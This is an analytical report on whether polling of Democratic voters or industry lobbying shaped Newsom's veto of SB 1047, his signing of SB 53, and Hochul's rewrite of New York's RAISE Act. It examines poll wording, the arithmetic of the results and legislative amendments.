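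Supporters of the bill replied to the members of Congress. *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), sent to Lofgren on 11 August, disputed several of her claims and argued that innovation and public safety were complementary. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, wrote to Pelosi and the eight signers in *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi was surprised that members of a Congress "mired in gridlock" on AI would try to obstruct a state.

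Gandhi's complaint applied even more strongly to Lofgren's statement after the veto. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill* (2024), she said that AI risk "should be handled at the federal level" and that Congress and the Biden administration were both making progress. Congress passed no frontier AI law in 2024 or 2025. She could consistently prefer waiting for a federal law to passing a state one, but that position left the developers of the largest models without binding safety duties in the meantime.

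### What Newsom accepted and rejected

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 without accepting all of its opponents' arguments. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a trade association for internet companies and its allies, argued that the harms the bill addressed were "entirely theoretical", since nobody had yet used a large AI model to cause mass casualties. Newsom disagreed, and he also rejected the view that states should leave AI to Washington.

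| Argument against SB 1047 | Who made it | Newsom's response |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophic harms are theoretical | NetChoice and, less bluntly, the House Democrats | Rejected. The state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" |
| AI regulation is a federal matter | Lofgren | Rejected. A California-only approach "may well be warranted" |
| The science is too immature | Lofgren and the House Democrats | Largely accepted. Rules need "empirical evidence and science" |
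| The bill would hold back innovation | Lofgren and business groups | Accepted as a risk |
| The bill overlooks small models and the way people use AI | Newsom himself | His main objection |

Newsom argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones, so a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wrote that the bill would impose strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. A law that met both criticisms would cover more models but regulate only their riskier uses. It would therefore apply to companies that SB 1047 did not cover, which business groups had not been asking for.

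Some supporters of the bill thought Newsom had exaggerated its burden. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the required safeguards mostly meant having, publishing and following a safety policy. The bill also contained heavier duties, such as yearly audits and a ban on releasing dangerous models, but Newsom did not single out either in his veto message.

Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 a year later casts doubt on whether regulating developers by size was his decisive objection to SB 1047. SB 53 also singles out developers by size, but it requires much less of them. The weight of the duties therefore seems to have mattered more to him than which companies had to bear them.

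### Did they know of the polls, and did anyone move?

The legislature delivered SB 1047 to Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it 20 days later. The YouGov poll and the joint AIPI poll both took place in the first week after delivery, and YouGov asked voters specifically whether he should sign the bill. His office very probably knew of at least one favourable poll, because two organisations campaigning for his signature had paid for polls. It probably also knew of the Bold Decision poll, which had appeared in Politico's California newsletter and gave him some reason to distrust all the figures.

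This evidence is circumstantial. Newsom did not mention polls or voters' wishes in his veto message. He responded to Wiener, to people who saw no problem to solve, and to people who wanted to leave the matter to the federal government. He mentioned the public only as people the state had to protect or the bill might mislead.

The members of Congress wrote their letters after Binder's poll in May and AIPI's polls in July and August. Their published objections concerned the science of AI safety and the bill's effect on the industry. The bill's popularity did little to answer such objections, since respondents could say that they wanted developers to test dangerous models, but not whether reliable tests existed. Political scientists call representatives who follow their own judgement on such matters trustees, and those who follow voters' instructions delegates. Lofgren's seat on the science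 committee gave her a better claim than most to act as a trustee on AI, but that role also meant that the polls did not limit what she did.

Irwin, an Assembly Democrat, voted for SB 1047 in committee on 18 June, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024), and against it on the floor ten weeks later. Between the two votes, Wiener softened the bill and AIPI published two polls showing large majorities in favour of it. Irwin may have had doubts all along, since legislators often vote to let a bill out of committee so that its author can keep working on it.

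Wiener made the largest move, toward the bill's opponents. In August he removed the new state division from the bill, just after AIPI found that most voters wanted to keep it. In a 19 August letter to Speaker Rivas, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren and Eshoo thanked Wiener and the Assembly for adding "flexibility and clarity", but they still saw "substantial problems" and remained opposed. Rivas voted for the bill nine days later. Pelosi renewed her objections after it passed.

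In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California needed safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors", and he promised to work with the legislature on another approach. This could have been a concession to public opinion, since he would have had less need to promise a replacement if he thought voters were indifferent. But he might have written the same thing out of conviction, or out of courtesy to a legislature that had passed the bill by a wide margin. It cannot be shown that the polls changed anything he did in 2024.

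The legislature could have overridden the veto with two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The 30 senators who had approved the bill were enough, but the Assembly was six votes short, and nine Democrats there had not voted. FastDemocracy's history of the bill ends with the veto still awaiting consideration. California's legislature has not overridden a governor in more than forty years, so its failure to try is better evidence of that custom than of members' views on SB 1047.

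### Lobbying, the economy and the stated reasons

Business groups opposed SB 1047 early. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces a committee analysis from before the August amendments that lists nine opponents, all business or industry associations. Google, start-up investors and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and defends open-source software, later spoke out against the bill, so the opposition extended beyond a few large companies protecting their profits.

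The same analysis lists about forty supporters, most of them AI safety groups, research organisations and small technology firms. Only a few, such as the progressive network Indivisible and a council of ironworkers' unions, could claim to speak for large numbers of ordinary Democrats. Politicians worry more about opinions that an organisation can turn into phone calls, donations and votes. Pollsters found wide support for SB 1047, but in the early summer it had little organisation behind it. Later backing from SEIU California helped fill that gap.

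The business group NetChoice cited the House Democrats' letter when it asked for a veto, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* cited Lofgren and Khanna. The Democrats' objections made it easier for Newsom, a Democratic governor, to veto a bill that a Democratic legislature had passed, because he could side with the industry on this bill and still agree with Pelosi and nearly a quarter of the state's House Democrats.

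Jennifer Barrera, the president of the California Chamber of Commerce, thanked Newsom for vetoing a bill that "would have stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024). The industry got the veto it lobbied for, but showing that the lobbying caused the veto would take evidence that Newsom would otherwise have signed the bill.

California's economy gave Newsom a reason to veto the bill apart from any lobbying, since a governor might worry about losing some of the state's AI companies. He opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The bill's co-sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, used the same figure against him in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), arguing that a veto in the industry's home state set back responsible AI development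 everywhere.

Protecting the industry could also be a response to voters. Most of Bold Decision's respondents wanted California to lead in AI. The question's wording encouraged that answer, but many people who wanted safety rules surely wanted the industry's jobs as well. Newsom could have believed that his veto gave up rules voters wanted in order to protect jobs they also wanted. Polls on a single bill don't show whether voters would choose jobs or safety rules if they couldn't have both.

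These explanations overlap too much to tell how much each influenced the decision. A worry about investment could have come from a lobbyist, from Newsom's own view of the economy or from the objections of Democrats he trusted. He signed a lighter bill a year later, which is consistent with all three.

### What the veto cost

Newsom's approval rating cannot be used to measure how much the veto hurt him among Democrats, because any effect would probably be too small to detect. Suppose a fifth of California Democrats heard about the veto, and it led a tenth of those to switch from approving of Newsom to disapproving. His approval among Democrats would fall by 2 points. If a pollster interviewed 400 Democrats before the veto and another 400 after it, the margin of error on the change would be about 7 points. Detecting a 2-point fall would take around 4,800 Democrats in each poll.

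Even a poll that large could not show what caused a change in Newsom's approval rating. He vetoed SB 1047 five weeks before a presidential election, when Democrats had stronger reasons to think well or badly of their party's leaders. He had also signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days, so a Democrat who followed the subject loosely might have known only that he was regulating AI, and approved. Others could dislike the veto without changing their opinion of his whole record. His approval rating would therefore be weak evidence of whether the veto hurt him politically, whether it fell or held steady.

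In a split-sample experiment, a pollster could isolate the veto's effect by telling only a random half of the Democrats about it before asking whether they approved of Newsom. The pollster would also have to ask whether they had already heard of the veto.

Elections are no more informative. Newsom could not run for a third term, so Californians could not vote him out over SB 1047. Eshoo and Cárdenas were retiring. Pelosi and the six signers who ran again all won in November 2024, but the March primaries came before they spoke out against the bill, and each faced a Republican in the general election. A Democratic voter who resented their position could punish them only by voting for the Republican or skipping that race.

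Breed lost that November to Daniel Lurie, another Democrat. Homelessness, drugs and crime dominated the campaign, so her defeat should not be attributed to her opposition to SB 1047. The Assembly Democrats who had voted against the bill had mixed results when they sought other offices. Luz Rivas won a seat in Congress and McCarty became mayor of Sacramento, but Low lost his congressional race to a fellow Democrat.

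## SB 53: a law signed with little polling of its own

At least six polls on SB 1047 came out in 2024, but no pollster appears to have published one that named or described SB 53 before Newsom signed it in September 2025, so there is no figure for how many Democrats supported the law. The closest evidence comes from two general surveys of Californians' attitudes to AI. Organisations that supported or praised SB 53 helped pay for both.

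### The surveys of 2025

TechEquity, a California group that campaigns on technology and economic inequality, commissioned the earlier survey. Its sister organisation, TechEquity Action, was a registered supporter of SB 53. The research firm Diffusion and its partners questioned 1,400 Californians between 29 April and 8 May, with a margin of error of 3.1 points, according to Diffusion's *California AI Compass*. TechEquity's *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025) reports that 55 percent of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI and 48 percent thought it was advancing too fast. Seventy percent wanted strong laws to make AI fair, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *People in California Want Strong Laws Governing AI*.

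Those laws need not resemble SB 53. TechEquity introduced its findings with the example of software that decides who gets housing, food or health care, and SB 53 does not regulate such decisions. Opinion also did not divide neatly by party. *Mapping California’s AI Tribes, From Optimists to Alarmed Populists* (Stone, 2025) describes a focus group in Fresno where a retired union organiser who was a lifelong Democrat and a young libertarian engineer both distrusted the companies building AI.

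The *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the subject of the bill. The researchers work with the California branch of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. YouGov interviewed 1,601 adult California residents in English and Spanish between 27 June and 24 July, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, funded the work, and its chief executive later praised SB 53 in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The Carnegie team took advice from outside experts but chose the questions itself.

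| Carnegie question | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government should make AI companies safety-test their most advanced systems and set out a detailed harm-prevention plan | 77 agree | Not given | Not given | Requires large developers to publish a plan, but sets no standard for tests |
| Safety should take priority over innovation | 53 strongly agree | 60 | 46 | No equivalent provision |
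| The state should protect technology workers who report unlawful uses of AI | 79 support | 86 | 84 | Protects some safety staff at frontier developers |
| California should create a public computing cluster for AI research | 45 support | 56 | 42 oppose | Sets up a consortium to plan one |

The question about testing and planning is the most relevant, but SB 53 requires only the plan and leaves the testing to developers. Someone could agree with the statement and either welcome SB 53 as a start or find it too weak. SB 1047 would have fit the statement at least as well, so the 77 percent figure doesn't show which bill Californians preferred.

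Klaus and colleagues did not publish a party split for this question. Democrats were more favourable than Republicans on every AI safeguard for which they published one, so Democratic agreement was probably above 77 percent, though this is a guess from that pattern. The wording may also have raised the total, because respondents were asked whether they agreed with a statement, a format that tends to inflate agreement, and the statement did not mention costs or objections. David Binder Research had found 77 percent support for SB 1047 with a similarly one-sided description.

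The question about safety and innovation at least put two goals in competition. Klaus and colleagues describe 60 percent of Democrats and 46 percent of Republicans as agreeing that safety should come first. These figures probably count only people who agreed strongly, since 53 percent of all adults did, and that falls between the two. If Democrats and Republicans made up 45 and 25 percent of the sample, roughly their shares of California's registered voters, the margins of error are about 5 and 7 points after allowing for weighting. The margin on the difference is then 8 to 9 points, so the 14-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the 2-point gap on whistleblowers could easily be.

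But "innovation" is an abstract thing to give up. In the same survey, 76 percent of Democrats said AI was important to the nation's economic growth and competitiveness. Many Democrats evidently wanted the industry to be both safe and successful, and a governor could reasonably think that a light law would satisfy them.

SB 53 also covers only some of the dangers that worried people. It deals with catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Thirty-eight percent of respondents listed AI's use for chemical, biological or radiological weapons among their biggest worries, compared with 56 percent for loss of human control and 72 percent for privacy. Seventy-nine percent of Democrats supported protecting workers whose jobs AI might displace, which SB 53 does not do. In Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might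 stand a chance*, Dean Ball, who had helped AIPI write its September 2024 question, said that requiring AI companies to disclose how they handled biological risks would not make the average American trust them more.

The sample included adults whether or not they were registered to vote, so the overall results may understate support among voters. Support for the whistleblower policy was 83 percent among registered voters and 60 percent among unregistered adults. Klaus and colleagues also recorded union membership, but their paper gives no figures for union members.

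The Carnegie survey came out on 9 October, ten days after Newsom signed SB 53, so press coverage of it could hardly have influenced his decision. Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the working group Newsom set up after the veto, so early results could have reached the governor's office privately, but there is no evidence that they did. Newsom could have known of TechEquity's findings, published in August. Transformer also reported in early September that recent polling showed most of his Democratic constituents didn't trust AI developers to regulate themselves.

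Later polling adds little. In May 2026 the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, and the firm Public Policy Polling surveyed a California district held by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte. Fifty-six percent opposed his efforts to weaken the state's laws on catastrophic AI risk (The Tech Oversight Project, *TOP-PPP POLL*, 2026). That suggests some support for SB 53 outside Democratic areas, but the question was about Obernolte's actions as well as the law, and the published summary has no figure for Democrats.

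### What Wiener gave up

Wiener's SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047 from the start. It did not ban the release of dangerous models, and his office stressed that it "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". Wiener then cut several of its strict provisions in the last weeks before the vote.

| | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 before the late cuts | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
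| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | From 2030 | None |
| Threshold for the main duties | Model cost over $100 million | Developer's revenue over $100 million | Developer's revenue over $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for repeat violations | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Besides the changes in the table, legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so an outside tester who finds a danger is not covered. For models used only inside the company, they allowed developers to send the state confidential summaries of risk assessments instead of including the assessments in public reports. They also barred cities and counties from passing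 their own frontier AI rules.

The timing fits the staff's explanation. On 11 August Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote to Newsom to ask for an easier way to comply. On 27 August Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that Wiener was negotiating with industry opponents while trying to persuade the governor to sign. By early September the bill no longer included the audits. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the weakening of the law to technology industry lobbying.

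These cuts probably won some votes in the legislature. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists 59 Assembly members in favour, 11 more than had voted for SB 1047. The 59 included Jacqui Irwin, who had voted against the earlier bill on the floor. The Senate's final vote, 29 to 8 according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), was almost the same as its 30 to 9 vote on SB 1047. The legislature had already passed a much stronger bill, so the agreement Wiener still needed was Newsom's.

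### How much of the industry accepted it

Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only cautious support, endorsed SB 53. In a letter to the legislature, which the Assembly committee's staff reproduced, the company welcomed disclosure rules in place of the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates" and wrote that the rules would formalise what it and many of its competitors already did. Such a law costs the company little and stops its rivals from saving money by dropping their own safety programmes.

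Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). GovTech names Meta and OpenAI among the bill's most vocal opponents and reports that large companies spent millions on a late campaign against it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed it to the end. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations asked for further amendments, including 60 days for companies to correct violations. They called a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" excessive.

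The opposition was still milder than in 2024. Transformer reported that companies now made their case mostly in Wiener's office instead of in newspaper articles. The Hill contrasted the bill's better reception with the objections of several California Democrats in Congress to SB 1047. After Newsom signed the bill, Meta and OpenAI both praised parts of the law. Their statements are weak evidence that they had wanted it, since a company gains little by attacking a law it must now obey.

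### The reasons Newsom gave

Newsom (2025) did not mention voters or polls in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*. He wrote that his working group's report offered a way to regulate AI "prudently and proactively", and that California could provide a model while the country had no national AI safety standards. He also said in the announcement from the Office of the Governor of California that the law "builds public trust". This at least acknowledges public unease, but the industry also wants the public to trust AI.

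The working group let Newsom approve a frontier AI bill without admitting that the veto had been a mistake. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent critic of SB 1047, co-led it with Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. In their report, they called for transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Transformer observed that the recommendations mostly matched the policies Newsom had just vetoed, although the report contained no serious discussion of legal liability.

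SB 53 did not follow all of the report's recommendations. The working group had emphasised independent evaluation, but the bill no longer required audits. The group had also warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because a small company can build a powerful model, as the Chinese firm DeepSeek had shown, but SB 53 uses a revenue threshold. Dropping the audits suited large developers, and the revenue threshold exempted smaller ones from most of the duties. The report can explain why Newsom wanted a transparency law, but not why the one he signed was so lenient.

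Federal policy had also changed since Newsom's 2024 veto message, in which he cited guidance that the AI Safety Institute was preparing under President Biden. By September 2025 Trump was president, his administration had called for removing federal regulations to speed up AI, and the Senate had recently struck out the moratorium on state laws. Newsom's office could now present SB 53 as filling a gap left by the federal government. This would appeal to Democratic voters who disliked Trump, whether or not they cared about frontier AI.

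Newsom wrote that if Washington adopted national standards at least as protective as SB 53, California would need to align its law with them, and he encouraged the legislature to do so. Lehane had asked him to treat developers as compliant if they signed the European Union's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law is narrower. It lets the state accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own, but only if they are at least as strict. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson calling the law "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government".

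Newsom's possible run for president in 2028 gave him reasons both to sign and to veto. Transformer suggested that taking on large technology companies could raise his standing with Democrats nationally. It also quoted Jim Steyer, founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, who told the *Sacramento Bee* that Newsom "needs money from the tech industry". Signing a mild safety law could win him some of that standing with Democrats at little risk to his funding from the industry.

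### Voters or industry

Available polling shows that Democrats favoured regulation in both 2024 and 2025, so their opinion alone cannot explain why Newsom signed in 2025 after vetoing in 2024. Democrats may have come to care more about AI in between, but no pollster asked them the same question about a frontier AI bill in both years. The documented differences are in the bill, the industry's response, the working group's report and the situation in Washington.

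Most of the companies and trade groups involved would have preferred no law, and Newsom could have vetoed SB 53 as he had SB 1047, so some pressure from outside the industry probably mattered. It may have come from voters or from organised groups. The bill's supporters included the state's labor federation and SEIU California, and KQED reports that more than 20 technology and youth safety organisations wrote to Newsom in its favour. Newsom had also promised in his SB 1047 veto message to work on a replacement, and a second veto would have broken that promise.

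Public support may have made it hard for Newsom to block every frontier AI law, while industry objections determined how strong the law could be. The facts also fit the explanation that he always wanted a modest transparency law and voters made no difference. His decision on the version with audits and $10 million penalties would have revealed more about voters' influence, because the industry objected more strongly to that version and available polling gave no sign that voters did too. Legislators removed those provisions before the bill reached him.

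It therefore seems more likely that Newsom signed SB 53 because it had been made tolerable to industry than because Democratic voters constrained him. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September 2026, near the end of his time as governor, he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations. He was evidently willing to go beyond SB 53 eventually, but an order issued a year later cannot show that voters influenced him in 2025.

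## The RAISE Act: 84 percent support and a weakened law

When Kathy Hochul decided on the RAISE Act, she was up for re-election in November 2026, whereas Newsom could not run for governor again. The act, unlike SB 53, also had its own poll. In May 2025, Beacon Research, a firm that has worked for New York Democrats and labor unions, found that 84 percent of the state's registered voters supported the bill and 8 percent opposed it. That December, Hochul tried to replace the bill's entire text with California's weaker law.

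### What Beacon published

Beacon interviewed 1,002 registered voters online on 15–20 May and put the uncertainty at 3.5 points either way. Matthew Shelter, who heads the firm, announced the results on 9 June, three days before the legislature passed the bill, in *NEW POLL* (Shelter, 2025). The article ran on the website Empire Report New York as "sponsored content", a label for material that someone has paid a site to publish. Shelter did not name the sponsor or whoever paid for the poll, and he printed neither the question nor the crosstabs. He gave these figures:

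| Beacon, May 2025 | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose the RAISE Act | 84 | 8 |
| – Democrats | 87 | Not given |
| – Republicans | 82 | Not given |
| – Unaffiliated voters | 71 | Not given |
| More or less likely to vote for a candidate who supports it | 64 | 4 |
| Think it will or won't make families safer | 60 | 9 |

Shelter described the act as requiring developers of the most advanced systems to test for catastrophic risks, such as disruption of the power grid. Developers that found serious threats would have to adopt "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the attorney general. If respondents read a similar description, they were answering nearly the same question that David Binder Research had asked about SB 1047, which also mentioned the power grid and reasonable safeguards and included no argument against the bill.

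Support among California Democrats was 82 percent on Binder's question and 68 percent on the one AIPI wrote with a critic of SB 1047. A drop of that size would put support for the RAISE Act among New York Democrats in the low 70s, still a large majority. This is a rough guess, because the drop comes from a different state and bill.

Sixty-four percent said they would be more likely to vote for a supporter of the act, but that result is harder to interpret. Like AIPI in California, Beacon reported how voters would respond to a candidate who supported the bill, but not to one who opposed it. Hochul could also sign a weaker version and still call herself a supporter.

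### Checking the figures

Shelter broke down support by region, party and race. In each breakdown, the groups' support levels, weighted by their shares of the sample, should average 84 percent. He did not publish those shares, but Siena College Research Institute's (2025) are a reasonable substitute because it surveyed 800 registered New York voters in June and weighted them to match the state's population and party registration.

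| Breakdown | Support in Beacon's poll | Siena's shares | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | New York City 87, suburbs 82, upstate 83 | 39, 26, 35 | 84 |
| Party | Democrats 87, Republicans 82, unaffiliated 71 | 49, 22, 28 | 81 |
| Race | White 90, Black 97, Hispanic 79 | 66, 15, 11 | 90, without all other voters |

The regional figures are consistent with 84 percent support overall, but the party figures come out 3 points low. The party figures would average 84 if only about a tenth of Beacon's respondents were unaffiliated, which is possible if Beacon counted people who lean towards a party as its supporters, as YouGov did in its SB 1047 poll.

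The racial figures are much harder to reconcile with the total. In an April survey by Marist Poll (2025), white voters were 60 percent of registered voters, Black voters 13 percent, Latino voters 15 percent and everyone else 12 percent. With those shares, the three groups in Beacon's poll contribute

0.60 × 90 + 0.13 × 97 + 0.15 × 79 = 78.5 points

to the total. The remaining 12 percent of voters have to supply the other 5.5 points, so only 5.5 ÷ 0.12, or 46 percent, of them can have supported the bill. With Siena's shares the answer is 17 percent. Even if Beacon rounded every figure in the most helpful direction, the results rise only to 54 and 29 percent.

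These remaining voters include Asian Americans, people of more than one race and people who did not give their race. They are unlikely to have been so much less supportive of AI safety than everyone else. More likely, at least one of the racial figures is wrong, or Beacon calculated them on a different basis from the total. If white support had been 82 percent instead of 90, for example, support among the remaining voters would be 86 percent with Marist's shares and 83 percent with Siena's, both close to the overall 84 percent.

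This doesn't discredit the total. Beacon found that 54 percent of voters, and 70 percent of Democrats, approved of Hochul's performance. Siena's June figures were 50 and 69 percent, so Beacon's sample looks politically typical. If about half its respondents were Democrats, the margin of error on their 87 percent support is 3 or 4 points. But the racial breakdown isn't reliable enough to use, and the party figures call for some caution because they come from the same unpublished tables.

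### No independent poll on the act

No independent pollster appears to have asked New Yorkers about the RAISE Act. The closest was a Siena poll on 23–26 June, less than two weeks after the act passed, which asked voters about five other bills awaiting Hochul's decision. One would have made state agencies disclose when they used AI. Voters supported it by 77 percent to 10, and Democrats by 80 to 10.

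High support like Beacon's 84 percent is normal for a little-known bill that promises protection, and it may not survive a public argument. In Siena College Research Institute's *Early Look at 2026* (2025), 76 percent of voters supported more surveillance cameras in state prisons, 67 percent a new advocate for utility customers, and 65 percent more power for the attorney general to sue businesses. Respondents had read one sentence about each bill and no objections. Support was much lower only for the bill on assisted dying, a subject on which most people have heard both sides, with 54 percent in favor and 28 percent opposed.

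A later survey, Siena College Research Institute's *NY Split on Pros and Cons of AI*, covered 810 state residents in March 2026, after Hochul signed the act. Forty-three percent thought AI's disadvantages were too great and 37 percent thought its advantages outweighed them. The institute did not report a question on frontier AI bills.

### Hochul's rewrite

New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature passes it. The governor signs the original text in return for legislators' promise to pass a second bill with the agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless legislators accepted California's text instead.

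Hochul sent them her changes on 9 December. People who had seen the document told Issie Lapowsky, writing for Transformer, that Hochul had struck out the whole bill and that her message was "Take it or leave it." These sources were anonymous and plainly preferred the original bill. But Bloomberg Government also saw the changes, and its *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reported that they removed key provisions the industry opposed.

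Legislators did not simply take it or leave it. In ten days of negotiation they won back some of what Hochul had removed:

| | As passed in June | Hochul's proposal | As agreed in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer may not release them | No ban | No ban, but the safety plan must include a warning |
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
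| Safety plan | Detailed protections that would reduce the risk | General approach to risks | Detailed account of how the developer handles risks |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or sooner if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The agreed law also requires developers to report an incident when they reasonably believe one has occurred, whereas Hochul's version would have required a report only when one definitely had. The sponsors gained a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Route Fifty reported that State Senator Andrew Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country, which was a fair claim when the only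 close rival was SB 53.

The law lost more when compared with the bill that passed. It dropped the ban on release, the only provision that would have stopped a developer from selling a model that had failed the developer's own tests. The revenue threshold exempts companies that train powerful models before they have much revenue. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, which is thought to be training large models without any revenue.

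Hochul's original proposal would also have added little to the rules these companies already faced. Large developers had to comply with SB 53 in California, so Lapowsky called a New York copy "largely redundant," except that New York's attorney general could also punish violations. One of her sources saw little difference between signing that version and vetoing the bill. The concessions gave New York's law some effect beyond SB 53's, mainly through faster reporting and the new office.

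Hochul wrote in her approval memorandum that she was "pleased to sign this bill" on the basis of the agreement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces the memorandum.

### The campaigns for her signature

In the six months after the bill passed, opponents tried to make it look unpopular, or at least risky. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbyists in New York, according to Transformer. One contract provided for "grassroots mobilization" through petitions, social media and community outreach. The group also spent over $100,000 on online ads about the RAISE Act and other state bills. Its Google ads on the act appeared more than six million times, and some of its Facebook ads gave viewers a form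 letter to send to Hochul.

The group evidently thought it was worth paying to persuade voters, or to convince the governor that voters were worried. But the six million views could have come from fewer people, and nobody published a poll showing that the advertisements changed anyone's mind.

The week Hochul sent back her changes, the industry-funded political committee Leading the Future began running advertisements against the act's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the committee had scared Hochul. The timing fits, but she must have been preparing a complete rewrite before the advertisements appeared. The committee had threatened Bores earlier, however, and that could have influenced her. Newsday reported that the committee later accepted the modified law.

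Both sides raised money for Hochul's campaign. David Dayen of The American Prospect reported that the investor Ron Conway, an opponent of the bill, and the trade group Tech:NYC had each held a fundraiser for her. Bores held one that raised $250,000. Some of Dayen's sources suspected that she had delayed her decision on the bill for months to collect from both sides. Her spokeswoman told Lapowsky that donations had no effect on the governor's decisions.

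Hochul may not have simply adopted the industry's demands. Dayen noted that Tech:NYC had publicly asked for a law closer to California's. But according to Lapowsky's sources, the group had privately preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, and Hochul's proposal went further than the group wanted.

The act's supporters used the Beacon poll in their campaign. The Petition Site's *Ask Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act* cited the 84 percent figure and described the bill in almost exactly Shelter's words. Transformer also cited the figure in an October article about the decision facing Hochul. Her staff probably knew of the figure, since the petition addressed to her relied on it and Shelter had included her approval rating in the same article.

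Some of the bill's supporters did not think the poll was their best argument. In December more than 150 New York parents, some of whom had lost children to harms they attributed to chatbots and social media, asked Hochul to sign the bill as passed. Their letter, organised by The Tech Oversight Project (2025) and another advocacy group, did not mention polling. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* urged readers to phone the governor's office. Letters and calls like these may tell a governor more about how strongly people feel than a poll can.

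Hochul's office did not mention the poll either. During the negotiations, her spokeswoman gave Axios, Lapowsky and Dayen the same statement, which presented New York as protecting "children, families, and consumers" in the absence of federal leadership. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) printed the statement beside a list of the protections Hochul wanted to remove.

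### A veto avoided, and a free hand with the text

Hochul had some reason to worry about voters when the bill passed. In Siena's June poll, 37 percent of voters wanted to re-elect her and 55 percent preferred someone else. Democrats favored re-electing her by only 53 to 38. But she led the Republicans Siena named by at least 20 points and her nearest Democratic rival by 37, so unhappy Democrats did not yet have a strong alternative.

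Hochul may have decided against a veto because she feared those voters. When she signed the bill, she wrote on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI" and that she did. A governor who thought voters were indifferent to AI safety would have had little reason to advertise the law this way. She also gave up several of her changes to reach a deal when she could have vetoed the bill instead, which suggests that a veto had some downside for her.

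A veto may have been politically risky for reasons other than public opinion, though. Both houses had passed the bill by large majorities, and a veto would have angered legislators Hochul needed for other business. Newsom's signature on SB 53 had also made it awkward for another Democratic governor to reject any law at all. Transformer reported in October that insiders thought a veto unlikely, and it pointed to SB 53 rather than the 84 percent support.

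There is less evidence that voters limited Hochul's changes to the text. She removed the ban on release, the lower threshold and most of the fines, all after Beacon's poll was public. The provisions she restored concerned reporting deadlines, the detail of safety plans and the state's oversight, none of which Shelter mentioned when describing the bill. Legislators and advocates had fought for these provisions, and their pressure explains the concessions better than the poll does.

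The poll could offer little guidance on the bill's text because Shelter's description did not mention the ban on release or the size of the fines. The 84 percent were therefore not clearly in favour of either. A voter who wanted developers to test their models and adopt safeguards might have been satisfied with the signed law, or appalled that a company could still release a model that failed. To find out, a pollster would have had to describe both versions and ask voters to choose. Nobody appears to have done so while Hochul was deciding, so she could sign a much weaker law without contradicting any published poll.

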